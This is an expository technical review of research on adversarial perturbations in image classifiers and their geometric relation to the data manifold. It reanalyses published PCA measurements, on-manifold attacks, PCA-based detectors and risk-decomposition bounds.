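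To test this in 2020, Li and colleagues trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet (5.9% test error) and a Wide-ResNet (9.1%). They used the leading principal components as a stand-in for the tangent space and computed the average PCA proportion of the gradients. For DenseNet, it was 0.040 at d = 300 and 0.273 at d = 800. At the same values of d, it was 0.056 and 0.352 for Wide-ResNet, and would be 0.098 and 0.260 for a random vector.

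Both networks are below chance at d = 300 and above it at d = 800. Subtracting one proportion from the other shows why:

| Principal components | Variance of the images | Random vector | DenseNet gradient | Wide-ResNet gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 96.85% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| 301–800 | 2.55% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801–3,072 | 0.60% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

The gradients have less of their squared length in the 300 components along which the images vary most than chance would explain. About 95% of random vectors would have between 8.3% and 11.3% there, and the gradients fall below that range. The missing share goes to components 301 to 800, which carry a small but real amount of variance. The last 2,272 components have the least variance and are the best candidates for perpendicular directions, but they hold only about as much of the DenseNet gradient as expected by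 chance, and less than that of the Wide-ResNet gradient.

Li and colleagues also used many small gradient steps to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that fools each network. The PCA proportion of this perturbation was almost identical to that of the gradient at every d. The table's results therefore apply to adversarial perturbations as well as gradients, at least for attacks that minimise L2 size.

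Comparing the gradient with a random direction helps explain its angle, but a network can be fragile even if its gradient is no closer to perpendicular than chance. If the first 300 components stand for the tangent space, removing the rest of the DenseNet gradient would move the boundary about 1/√0.040 = 5 times as far away, to first order. For a gradient in a random direction, the factor would be 1/√0.098, or 3.2. So most of the perpendicular part's effect on distance would remain even if training did not favor perpendicular directions.

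### The middle components

A second set of networks shows the same concentration in the middle. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, examined 12 networks from a benchmark, three for each of four tasks. Two tasks used CIFAR-10, one with altered copies of the training images and one without. The other two used photographs of house numbers and CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton found a nearby point on the decision boundary and wrote the step from the image to that point as a weighted sum of principal components.

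Mouton then sorted the components into three groups. The top components, which together explain 70% of the variance, held less than about 1% of the perturbation. The middle components, which explain the next 29%, had the highest average contribution per component. The lowest components, which explain the last 1%, each contributed little but together held between 40% and 80% of the perturbation, depending on the network and the task.

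These shares also need to be compared with chance. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' figures imply that 99% of the variance takes between 300 and 800 components. The lowest group then contains 74% to 90% of all components, so a random vector would have that much of its length there. A share of 40% to 80% is mostly below this. The top group's share is hard to interpret without knowing how many components the group contains. If it contained 30 of the 3,072, for example, a random vector would have only 1% of its length there.

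Mouton's shares also differ from PCA proportions because they add up absolute weights instead of squares. Suppose a perturbation has a weight of 10 on one component and 1 on each of 100 others. The single component holds half of the squared length (100 out of 200) but only 9% of the total absolute weight (10 out of 110). Adding up absolute weights therefore gives large groups of small weights a larger share, so the lowest components would probably hold even less than 40% to 80% of the squared length.

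Within each task, the three networks had similar distributions, except for the worst network in three of the tasks. Mouton suggests that this similarity could explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The inference is weak because taking absolute values discards the signs, so perturbations that point in different directions can have the same distribution. For example, in two dimensions, the steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same distribution over the components but are perpendicular.

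### Larger images and a lower chance level

Li and colleagues repeated their measurement on the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 400 components, which carry 90% of the variance. For four networks with ordinary training, the average PCA proportion was 0.011 (Inception-v3), 0.018 (VGG-16), 0.020 (ResNet-50) and 0.021 (ResNet-152). These proportions are smaller than the ones for CIFAR-10, but the chance level is lower by a much larger factor. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for such networks, has 150,528 input numbers, so a random vector would have a proportion of 400/150,528, or 0.0027. At 299 × 299 pixels it would be 0.0015. The measured values are between 4 and 14 times as large as these chance levels. Chance would reach 0.011, the lowest measured value, only if the images were as small as 110 × 110 pixels.

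The gradients of ordinary ImageNet networks lie along the leading principal components more than a random vector does. The first 6,351 components, which carry 99% of the variance, contained between 0.333 and 0.628 of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.042 expected for a random vector at 224 × 224 pixels. Whether the gradient looks perpendicular also depends on how many components are used to represent the tangent space. The ResNet-50 gradient is about 8 degrees from the normal space when the first 400 are used, and about 42 degrees when the first 6,351 are used.

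Differences in resolution could produce this reversal even if ImageNet networks treat their data the same way, because the chance level depends on resolution. Suppose someone enlarges every CIFAR-10 image to 64 × 64 pixels by repeating each pixel four times, and adds a step before the DenseNet that averages each block of four. The classifier gives the same outputs, and its PCA proportion at d = 300 is still 0.040. But there are now 12,288 inputs, so the chance level drops from 0.098 to 0.024, and the proportion is well above chance instead of well below it.

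Comparing groups of components is less sensitive to this. In all four ordinary ImageNet networks, as in the CIFAR-10 networks, components 401 to 6,351 each hold more of the gradient on average than the first 400 do. At 224 × 224 pixels, they also hold over ten times as much per component as the remaining 144,177. Nearly all the components in the normal space belong to this last group, but each one affects the networks very little. The smallest eigenvalues are therefore a poor guide to where these networks are most sensitive for an attacker who chooses single components.

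### Changes during training, and the link to fragility

Li and colleagues also tracked the PCA proportion on CIFAR-10 during training. It was low before training, peaked after the first pass through the data, and then declined over the remaining passes. Both networks showed this pattern at both d = 300 and d = 800.

Leftover starting weights can explain the early rise, when training adds weight along the data, but not the later decline, because only the weights along the data grow. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to small-scale features, such as textures, which vary little from image to image but help to predict the class. A network would first learn the large-scale differences between images and later add the small-scale ones to improve its accuracy. This explanation also fits the high share of the gradient in components 301 to 800, where the images still vary enough for a network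 to learn from them. Tanay and Griffin saw a similar shift towards low-variance components when they weakened the regularisation of their linear classifiers.

If leaking makes networks fragile, fooling those with a higher tangent share should require larger perturbations. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with eight models, the four ordinary networks and four that their developers had tried to make robust. They fitted a straight line to predict the average size of the smallest perturbation they found from the square root of the PCA proportion. With 400 components, the line accounted for 94% of the variation between models (R² = 0.94), but with 6,351 components R² fell to 0.32. Using the inverse of the gradient's length as the predictor instead gave an R² of 0.90.

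The R² of 0.94 depends heavily on two models that had gone through large-scale adversarial training. They have by far the highest proportions (0.145 and 0.152) and largest perturbations (1.95 and 2.33). Recomputing R² from the published values gives 0.60 without these two models and 0.26 for the four ordinary networks alone. The correlation shows that adversarially trained networks have less perpendicular gradients and more distant boundaries, but it is weak evidence that the angle explains differences between ordinary networks. Li and colleagues have better evidence for a causal link on CIFAR-10, where training on images projected onto the leading components raised both the PCA proportion and the perturbation size.

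### Tangent spaces from autoencoders

Unlike global PCA, Shamir and colleagues estimated a separate tangent space for each image. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from it. They changed each of the k numbers in the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These k directions of change span the estimated tangent space.

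They then ran PGD with the L2 norm against a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They stopped each attack as soon as the predicted class changed, and divided the length of the whole perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. A higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation, and a random vector in n dimensions has a ratio of about √(n/k). The two share columns below give the on-manifold part's share of the squared length, which is roughly 1 divided by the square of the ratio.

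| Dataset | k and n | Ratio | Ratio by chance | On-manifold share | Share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

All three ratios correspond to perturbations within 16 degrees of the normal space, so Shamir and colleagues are accurate in calling them "roughly perpendicular". The CIFAR-10 perturbations are about 1.5 degrees closer to perpendicular than a random vector would be, but the MNIST and ImageNet perturbations are farther from perpendicular than a random vector. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it well.

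Shamir and colleagues also measured how much the on-manifold part contributes to the error by adding only that part to the image and recording how far the score of the wrong class rose relative to the score of the right one. The rise was 8% of the whole perturbation's effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. They conclude that the networks rely mainly on the off-manifold part, which is true, but the result isn't independent evidence of a preference for it. If the scores are nearly linear close to the image and the perturbation follows the gradient, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The three percentages are close to the shares in the table, and those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are also close to chance.

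Shamir and colleagues restricted attacks to the estimated normal space, which removes the on-manifold part of the perturbation. These attacks needed perturbations only 3%, 1% and 2% larger than unrestricted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, respectively. For a linear classifier with a random gradient, the increases would be about 1%, 2% and 1%. In such high dimensions, nearly any gradient would give increases this small.

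The tangent spaces are uncertain. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. Each tangent space is also taken at the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image rather than at the original. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between the two, about 26 times the average perturbation size of 0.30. Their figure for the mean squared error implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is larger than the average perturbation. If the manifold curves noticeably over such a distance, the tangent space could easily be off by a few degrees, and the difference from chance on CIFAR-10 is only 1.5 degrees.

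### Embeddings in vision-language models

More recently, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, looked for the same geometry inside a network in order to detect attacks. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that they can compare with the embedding of a caption. The study used a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer ImageNet test set. The embeddings of adversarial images had more of their squared length in the lowest-variance directions than those of clean images. The adversarial embeddings were also further from the subspace spanned by the first 10 principal components of the clean embeddings.

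Both comparisons are with clean embeddings, so they don't show whether an attack is more perpendicular than a random displacement, which would also add length in directions that clean embeddings hardly use. The attacks also target the embedding directly, so they were partly built to produce unusual embeddings.

The theory behind *GeoDetect* predicts a displacement that is not perpendicular at all. Under the assumption that the embeddings follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues derive the best adversarial embedding for a clean embedding z as

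z* = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z

where λ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. Along a principal component with variance σ, this multiplies the embedding by λ/(σ + λ). With λ = 0.01, a component with variance 1 shrinks to about 1% of its value, while a component with variance 0.0001 keeps 99%. Almost all of the movement is therefore along the high-variance components. The low-variance components take up a larger share of the result only because the others have shrunk.

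One of the measurements supports this, because clean and adversarial embeddings differed most in their distribution along the leading components, especially the first 20. An attack on CLIP may thus move an embedding far along the directions in which clean embeddings vary and still leave it where clean embeddings rarely occur. This doesn't determine the angle of the pixel perturbation, because the image encoder is nonlinear and can turn a pixel change perpendicular to the data manifold into an embedding change in any direction.

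## Can perturbations along the data fool classifiers too?

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations are roughly as perpendicular to the data as a random vector. We can't tell from unrestricted attacks whether the perpendicular part is necessary, because almost every direction has one. Several researchers have therefore removed all or most of that part and attacked with what remained. If the perpendicular part were necessary, moving an image along the data would change the classifier's prediction only by turning the image into a real member of another class.

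### Searching inside a generative model

An attacker who wants to stay on the manifold needs a way to produce only points that lie on it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used generative models for this. As in an autoencoder, an encoder gives each image a short latent code, and a decoder turns codes into images. Changing the code moves the image along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. For an image with code z and true label y, they looked for the change ζ that maximises

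L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3. Here f is the classifier, dec is the decoder and L is the loss. The search follows gradients, as PGD does, but it takes its steps in the space of codes.

A step along the manifold can also turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that labels the new image "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count a perturbed image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. To enforce this, they trained a separate decoder for each class, so that the decoder for 5s should produce only 5s.

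They attacked small convolutional networks on four datasets. For FONTS, they made the images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (portraits), they used learned decoders. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets. A person could describe the changes, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they usually changed the image more.

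This refutes the claim that adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the data manifold by nature. The FONTS result is the strongest evidence, because the other results rely on a learned decoder, which sometimes produces images off the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues describe most of their CelebA results as not very realistic.

They also ran unrestricted PGD and measured how far the perturbed images were from the manifold. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the distance was about equal to the length of the perturbation. They conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. But a random perturbation would too, because the manifold around each letter has only 6 dimensions out of 784, one for each transformation parameter. The distance for a random perturbation would be 99.6% of its length. On EMNIST,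 where they approximated the manifold with the 50 nearest neighbours, it would be about 97%.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the loss is constant on the manifold near an image, its slope is zero along every tangent direction, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. But training only makes the loss nearly constant, and a nearly constant loss can still have a gradient along the manifold. The two-input classifier with k = 0 is an example, if its score is multiplied by 10 and the data fill short stretches around x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. The logistic loss at x₁ = 1 is about 0.00005 and hardly changes nearby, yet its gradient points entirely along the data.

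### Are these ordinary errors?

Stutz and colleagues call on-manifold adversarial examples generalisation errors, because the source of the data could have produced them and a large enough test set would contain images like them. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell as the number of training images grew. The link between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of unrestricted attacks barely changed with test error.

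The two-input example behaves the same way, because adding more data on the line still leaves k undetermined. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced test error, most clearly on FONTS when there were few training images.

Still, a low test error doesn't guarantee that on-manifold attacks will fail, because even when errors are rare, an attacker needs only one nearby. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and a classifier is wrong on ten stretches of length 0.001, with their centres 0.1 apart. Its test error is 1%, but every point is within 0.05 of an error, so an attacker who can move that far along the line always succeeds.

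*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) ran the latent-code search against larger networks. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack, under ordinary PGD, and under PGD on the latent codes.

| Network and dataset | Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
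| LeNet, MNIST | adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For the networks with ordinary training, this is true only on CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained networks, it is true by a wide margin on all three datasets, but the two attacks don't have comparable limits. The on-manifold attack limits the change to an image's code, which doesn't keep the change in pixels small, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Even when the code is unchanged, the decoder returns a reconstruction instead of the original image. Adversarial training prepares a network for small pixel changes,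 so it is not surprising that the network fails against larger ones.

### Detectors based on principal components

Principal components let researchers control the direction and size of a perturbation at the same time. They were first used in this debate for defence. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images had more weight than natural images on late principal components, the ones with low variance, and proposed using this difference to detect them. Such a detector would be hard to evade if adversarial perturbations had to be perpendicular to the data.

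Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the idea by averaging the absolute size of each component over many images. On MNIST, like Hendrycks and Gimpel, they found no difference between natural and adversarial images in the first components and a large difference in the later ones. They traced this difference to the image borders. Border pixels in MNIST are almost always zero, so the last 74 of the 784 components carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks leave faint grey on the border, which gives these components values that natural digits never have. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference.

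The CIFAR-10 perturbations are probably too small for this test to detect in the late components, so the result doesn't show that they avoid those components. The average perturbation that fooled an undefended network had an L2 size of 0.169, which is 0.003 per component if spread evenly over all 3,072. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the variances that Li and colleagues report imply that the images typically measure about 0.02 along each of the last 2,272 components. Adding 0.003 in a random direction raises this by about 1%.

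Carlini and Wagner then built adversarial images that differ from the originals only in the first k components. The detector could not detect these images because the later components were unchanged. Carlini and Wagner ran the same kind of attack on a related defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, in which the classifier receives only the first K components. Of 26 fully connected MNIST networks, with K between 9 and 784, the one with K = 25 was the hardest to fool. Fooling it required perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling the network with all 784 components. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was even harder to fool. Projecting the images onto the leading components before passing them to a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

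So a perturbation doesn't need low-variance components to fool a classifier, and a detector that relies on these components will miss attacks designed to avoid them. But low-variance components can still make attacks easier, as the threefold difference between the fully connected networks suggests.

An attack confined to the leading components may still leave the manifold. If the data lie on a circle on a flat table, for example, a step along the radius stays within the first two components but leaves the circle. Similarly, adding a pattern made from the first 25 components to a digit will usually produce an image that nobody would write. Carlini and Wagner therefore show that adversarial perturbations don't need low-variance directions. The evidence that they don't need to leave the manifold either comes mainly from the FONTS experiment.

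Later work suggests that the trace an adversarial perturbation leaves in the principal components also depends on the attack. In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) report that a simple PCA defence was very successful against Carlini and Wagner's attack but less so against FGSM.

### High variance against low variance

Whether perturbations along high-variance or low-variance components fool a classifier more easily depends on how the perturbations' sizes are matched. The comparison matters for any attack that relies on low-variance components.

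On CIFAR-10, the average variance of the first 300 principal components is about 1,200 times that of the last 2,272. If each perturbation is scaled to the standard deviation of the data along its component, the high-variance perturbations are about 35 times as long as the low-variance ones, so they would do more damage even to a classifier ten times as sensitive, per unit of length, to low-variance changes.

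Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of the training images in each class. They then ran PGD with a limit on the perturbation's L2 size, confining the perturbation to the first or the last 500 components. A Wide-ResNet-28 with ordinary training classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the first 500 components, 22% when it used the last 500, and 5% when it used all 3,072.

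High-variance perturbations did more damage, but low-variance ones also did considerable damage. The gap is about what one would expect from the gradients Li and colleagues measured. If the gradient of their Wide-ResNet is spread evenly within each group of components, the first 500 components hold about 17% of its squared length and any 500 of the late ones hold about 14%. Most of that 17% comes from components 301 to 500, which belong to the middle range where these networks are most sensitive.

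The damage done by a low-variance perturbation of a given size also depends on what the attacker knows, and it can range from almost none to severe. Xiao and colleagues used the network's gradient to find the best combination of the last 500 components. A random combination of the same size would typically have only about 4% (1/√500) as much effect on the score.

Xiao and colleagues report the same ranking for an adversarially trained network, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for attacks restricted to 1,000 components from either end, and their text assigns the lower accuracy to the low-variance components, which contradicts their conclusion. Both accuracies are also below the 73.22% they report under unrestricted PGD. A restricted attack shouldn't reduce accuracy more than an unrestricted one of the same size, so the size limits may have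 differed.

### A case with a known distribution

For data from a known distribution, the effect of variance can be worked out exactly. Xiao and colleagues study two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are λᵢ. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, which grows as an input becomes less probable. The attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty of P/2 times the squared length of the perturbation. If an input differs from its class mean by u along a component with variance λ, the best step along that component is

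δ = u / (Pλ − 1)

as long as Pλ is greater than 1. A typical u is √λ. With P = 200, the step is about 0.005 along a component with variance 1 and 0.1 along one with variance 0.01. On average, the loss rises by 0.005 along the high-variance component and by 1.5 along the low-variance one. For a variance of 1/200 or less, the attacker can raise the loss without limit.

The picture changes if the penalty applies to a latent code. Without noise, changing one entry of the code by 1 moves the input by √λ along the matching component, which is one standard deviation of the data. The average rise in the loss is then

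½ · [(P / (P − 1))² − 1]

for every component, whatever its variance. So in this model, low-variance components are more vulnerable if the size of a perturbation is measured in pixels, and equally vulnerable if it is measured in standard deviations.

The model may also explain why adversarial training on pixel perturbations gives little protection against attacks on the codes. Xiao and colleagues derive how such training changes the variances the classifier assumes. In the example with P = 200, the training raises the variance of 0.01 by 87% but the variance of 1 by only 1%, so the classifier adapts almost entirely to changes along the low-variance component.

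However, a less probable input isn't necessarily a misclassified one. The classifier in this model returns the sign of

Σᵢ (μᵢ/λᵢ) · xᵢ

where μᵢ and xᵢ are the parts of the mean and the input along component i. A small λᵢ increases the weight on a component only if the class means differ along it. If they don't, μᵢ is zero and the classifier ignores the component, however little the data vary there.

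### Splitting the risk into two parts

Most perturbations are partly tangent and partly perpendicular. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, who are a different group from the Zhang, Tian and colleagues behind the PCA attack, asked whether the two parts account for the whole risk. They define four quantities for a classifier and a largest L2 size ε:

- The standard risk, R_std, is the probability of an error on an unperturbed input.
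- The adversarial risk, R_adv(ε), is the probability that some point within ε of the input is misclassified.
- The normal risk, R_nor(ε), is the probability that a perpendicular step of length at most ε leads to an error.
- The on-manifold risk, R_in(ε), is the probability that some point on the manifold within ε is misclassified.

The normal risk and the on-manifold risk are each at most R_adv(ε), because they restrict the attacker. In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that

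R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + N(ε)

The extra term N(ε) covers inputs that stay correctly classified after any perpendicular step of up to ε or any on-manifold step of up to 2ε, but have a neighbour on the manifold within 2ε that a perpendicular step can push into an error. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has a single nearest point on it. For a circle of radius 1, this means ε must be less than 1.

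For the main step of the proof, suppose x′ is misclassified and lies within ε of the input x, and let x″ be the point on the manifold nearest to x′. The distance from x′ to x″ is at most ε, so x″ is at most 2ε from x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x counts towards the on-manifold risk. Otherwise, the perpendicular step from x″ to x′ leads to an error, so x has a vulnerable neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the extra term is necessary. Their data fill a line of length 1 and all have the same label, and the classifier labels the whole line correctly. Its decision boundary is 1 above and below the line, except over n slots of width 1/n², where it comes within ε/2 of the line. The standard and on-manifold risks are zero. Only points inside the slots are vulnerable to perpendicular steps, so the normal risk is n · 1/n², or 1/n. But when n is large enough, every point on the line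 is so close to a slot that a slanted step can reach the boundary.

With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the normal risk is 1% and the adversarial risk is 100%. From halfway between two slots, the attacker has to move about 0.005 along the line and 0.05 away from it. Because this step is within 6 degrees of perpendicular, the example shows that counting only exactly perpendicular steps can miss almost all of the adversarial risk, but it isn't evidence that classifiers are robust to perturbations perpendicular to their data.

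In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that the adversarial risk can be nonzero even when the normal and on-manifold risks are both zero. In the example, the normal risk only approaches zero as n grows. If it is exactly zero, they prove that N(ε) disappears, which leaves

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_in(2ε)

The right-hand side is zero in the example, so the adversarial risk would have to be zero too.

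The same group later estimated these risks for ResNet18 networks on real images, using an autoencoder to represent the manifold (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*). They allowed perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1.5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 0.25 on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Standard risk | On-manifold risk | Normal risk | Sum of the three | Adversarial risk |
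|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The on-manifold attacks sometimes succeeded even with a limit on pixel changes. By definition, the on-manifold risk includes inputs that the network already gets wrong. Subtracting the standard risk leaves the images that the network got wrong only after an on-manifold perturbation, which were about 6% on MNIST, 5% on Fashion-MNIST and 14% on SVHN.

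The normal risk is much higher, as expected when nearly all directions are perpendicular. On MNIST, however, the three risks add up to less than the adversarial risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra term, which they couldn't compute, may be large, or that their searches missed some successful perturbations. Missed perturbations are a likely cause, because Shamir and colleagues needed perturbations only 3% larger on MNIST when they restricted their attack to the normal space. A thorough search there should therefore succeed nearly as often as an unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly generated perpendicular directions and searched along each, so their estimate of 0.51 is probably well below the true normal risk.

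## How do attacks work that use principal components and no model?

Shamir and colleagues found that attacks confined to directions perpendicular to the data manifold needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks. But their attacks used the network's gradient to choose one direction out of thousands, and an attacker who has only the data must choose without it. *Principal Component Adversarial Example* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2020) proposed using principal component analysis to make that choice.

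### The adversarial region

Zhang, Tian and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had blamed adversarial examples on weak classifiers or difficult tasks, which does little to explain how the examples arise or why they transfer. They also criticized existing attacks for needing a trained classifier and for depending heavily on the choice of classifier for their success.

As an alternative, the 2020 paper proposes the adversarial region, a concept that explains adversarial examples as perturbations perpendicular to the tangent plane of the data manifold. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) had already used the term for the connected region around an adversarial example in which every point fools the classifier in a similar way. Finding that region requires a classifier, whereas the 2020 version seems to depend only on the data.

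The two meanings refer to different regions in the two-input example, where all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + k·x₂. In the 2020 sense, the region presumably lies just above and below the line, whatever the classifier. In the older sense, it starts where the predicted label changes, which is 0.1 below the point (1, 0) when k = 10. When k = 0, no step perpendicular to the line reaches it.

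The argument for attacking without a model seems to be that adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the data manifold, and low-variance principal components estimate the perpendicular directions. Those directions are a property of the data, so PCA would supply adversarial perturbations without a classifier. But this follows only if perpendicular perturbations are usually adversarial, which is the converse of the first premise. That is doubtful for photographs, because random noise is also nearly perpendicular to the data, yet small amounts of it have little effect on a classifier.

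### A reconstruction of the procedure

The public abstract names PCA as the method but doesn't give the algorithm. The following procedure is a reconstruction of the simplest attack that fits that description, and the published attack may differ.

1. Choose a set of data points and subtract their mean.
2. Compute their covariance matrix C, with its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
3. Keep the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, u₁, …, uᵣ.
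4. Add a bounded combination of them to the image x:

x′ = x + Σⱼ cⱼuⱼ, with Σⱼ cⱼ² ≤ ε²

Here ε is the largest L2 size allowed. If a pixel value ends up outside the valid range, the attacker clips it.

Suppose the data have three principal components with variances 4, 1 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 2, 1 and 0.1. A step of L2 size 0.5 from the mean is a quarter of a standard deviation along the first component, half of one along the second and five along the third. Only the step along the third produces a very unusual point. If the data follow a normal distribution, about 80% of points lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean along the first component, but fewer than one in a million lie more than five standard deviations from it along the third.

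For a step δ, the squared distance in standard deviations is δᵀC⁻¹δ, which equals 0.0625, 0.25 and 25 for the three steps. Among steps of a given length, this distance is largest for a step along the component with the smallest eigenvalue, so the procedure finds the small change that is most unusual for the data. The formula doesn't use labels or a classifier's errors.

The contrast is just as large in CIFAR-10 photographs. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a step of 0.5 is roughly 0.6 standard deviations along an average principal component among the first 300, and more than 20 along an average one among the last 2,272.

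The result also depends on which data points go into the covariance matrix. An attacker who uses the whole dataset gets one fixed set of directions and could add the same perturbation to every image. Using a single class requires labels and can give completely different directions. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 1 and −1 on some axis, and each has a variance of 0.01 around its mean. Within one class, the variance along the axis is 0.01, so an attack that uses low-variance directions might select it. Across all the data, the variance is 1.01 because it includes the difference between the classes, so the attack would not select that axis. An attack based on single-class PCA can therefore move an image toward the other class, and a long enough step produces a real member of that class instead of an adversarial example.

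The third option is to run PCA locally, on the points nearest each image. AI Village suggests using a few hundred. The attacker has to repeat the PCA for every image, and with so few neighbours, most of CIFAR-10's dimensions have zero variance, so PCA can't rank them.

The components with the smallest eigenvalues may not be the right ones to keep, either. Mouton measured a large contribution from the middle components, so he suggests that the dimples proposed by Shamir and colleagues may lie along them. An attacker who followed this suggestion would skip the directions most perpendicular to the manifold and use ones along which photographs still vary a little. But the attacker would need to know which components count as the middle ones, and Mouton learned this by attacking networks.

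Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can replace every entry of the perturbation with ε or −ε, as FGSM does, or shrink the perturbation until its largest entry equals ε. Replacing the entries typically turns the perturbation by 37 degrees, which puts about 36% of its squared length outside the chosen direction, some of it probably along high-variance components. Shrinking preserves the direction, but with 3,072 entries the result is only about a quarter as long as the perturbation made of ε and −ε.

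### The sign and the mixture

The procedure leaves the weights cⱼ open, and they decide whether the attack works. With a single component, the only choice is the sign. Suppose a classifier for the data with variances 4, 1 and 0.01 returns the sign of

x₁ + 4x₃

A classifier with the score x₁ + 4x₃ gives the point (1, 0, 0) a score of 1. Subtracting 0.5 along the third component lowers the score to −1 and changes the label. Adding 0.5 raises it to 3, which makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. For a classifier with the score x₁ − 4x₃, the effects are reversed. Flipping the third axis turns one classifier into the other but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so no calculation from that matrix can determine which sign changes the label.

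Adding the same vector to all images doesn't avoid the problem, because it shifts a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every image. With two classes, the perturbation can therefore fool the classifier on images from only one class.

With more components, the attacker also has to choose the mixture. Suppose there is a fourth component, also with a variance of 0.01, and the score is

x₁ + 3x₃ + 4x₄

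The best mixture of the last two components is (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.5 along it changes the score by 2.5. A step of the same length changes the score by 1.5 along the third component alone, by 2 along the fourth, and not at all along (0.8, −0.6). The data vary equally little in all these directions, so PCA gives no basis for choosing between them. The two eigenvectors are themselves arbitrary, because any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would do equally well, and rounding errors determine which pair the software returns.

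The number of sign combinations doubles with each added component, so 20 components of equal weight already allow more than a million. Xiao and colleagues didn't have to choose among combinations in their attacks on the lowest components, because the network's gradient determined the sign and weight of each component.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues must have used some rule to set the weights, since their method returns a specific image, but the abstract doesn't mention one. Any information the attack uses beyond the covariance matrix would have to be in that rule.

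### The claims about transfer and defences

Zhang, Tian and colleagues report confirming the adversarial region on a synthetic dataset. On real datasets, they describe their examples' transfer as "competitive or even strong" compared with attacks that use a model. The idea is presumably that networks trained on the same data share the directions perpendicular to that data. They also report that their attack withstands defences better than earlier attacks.

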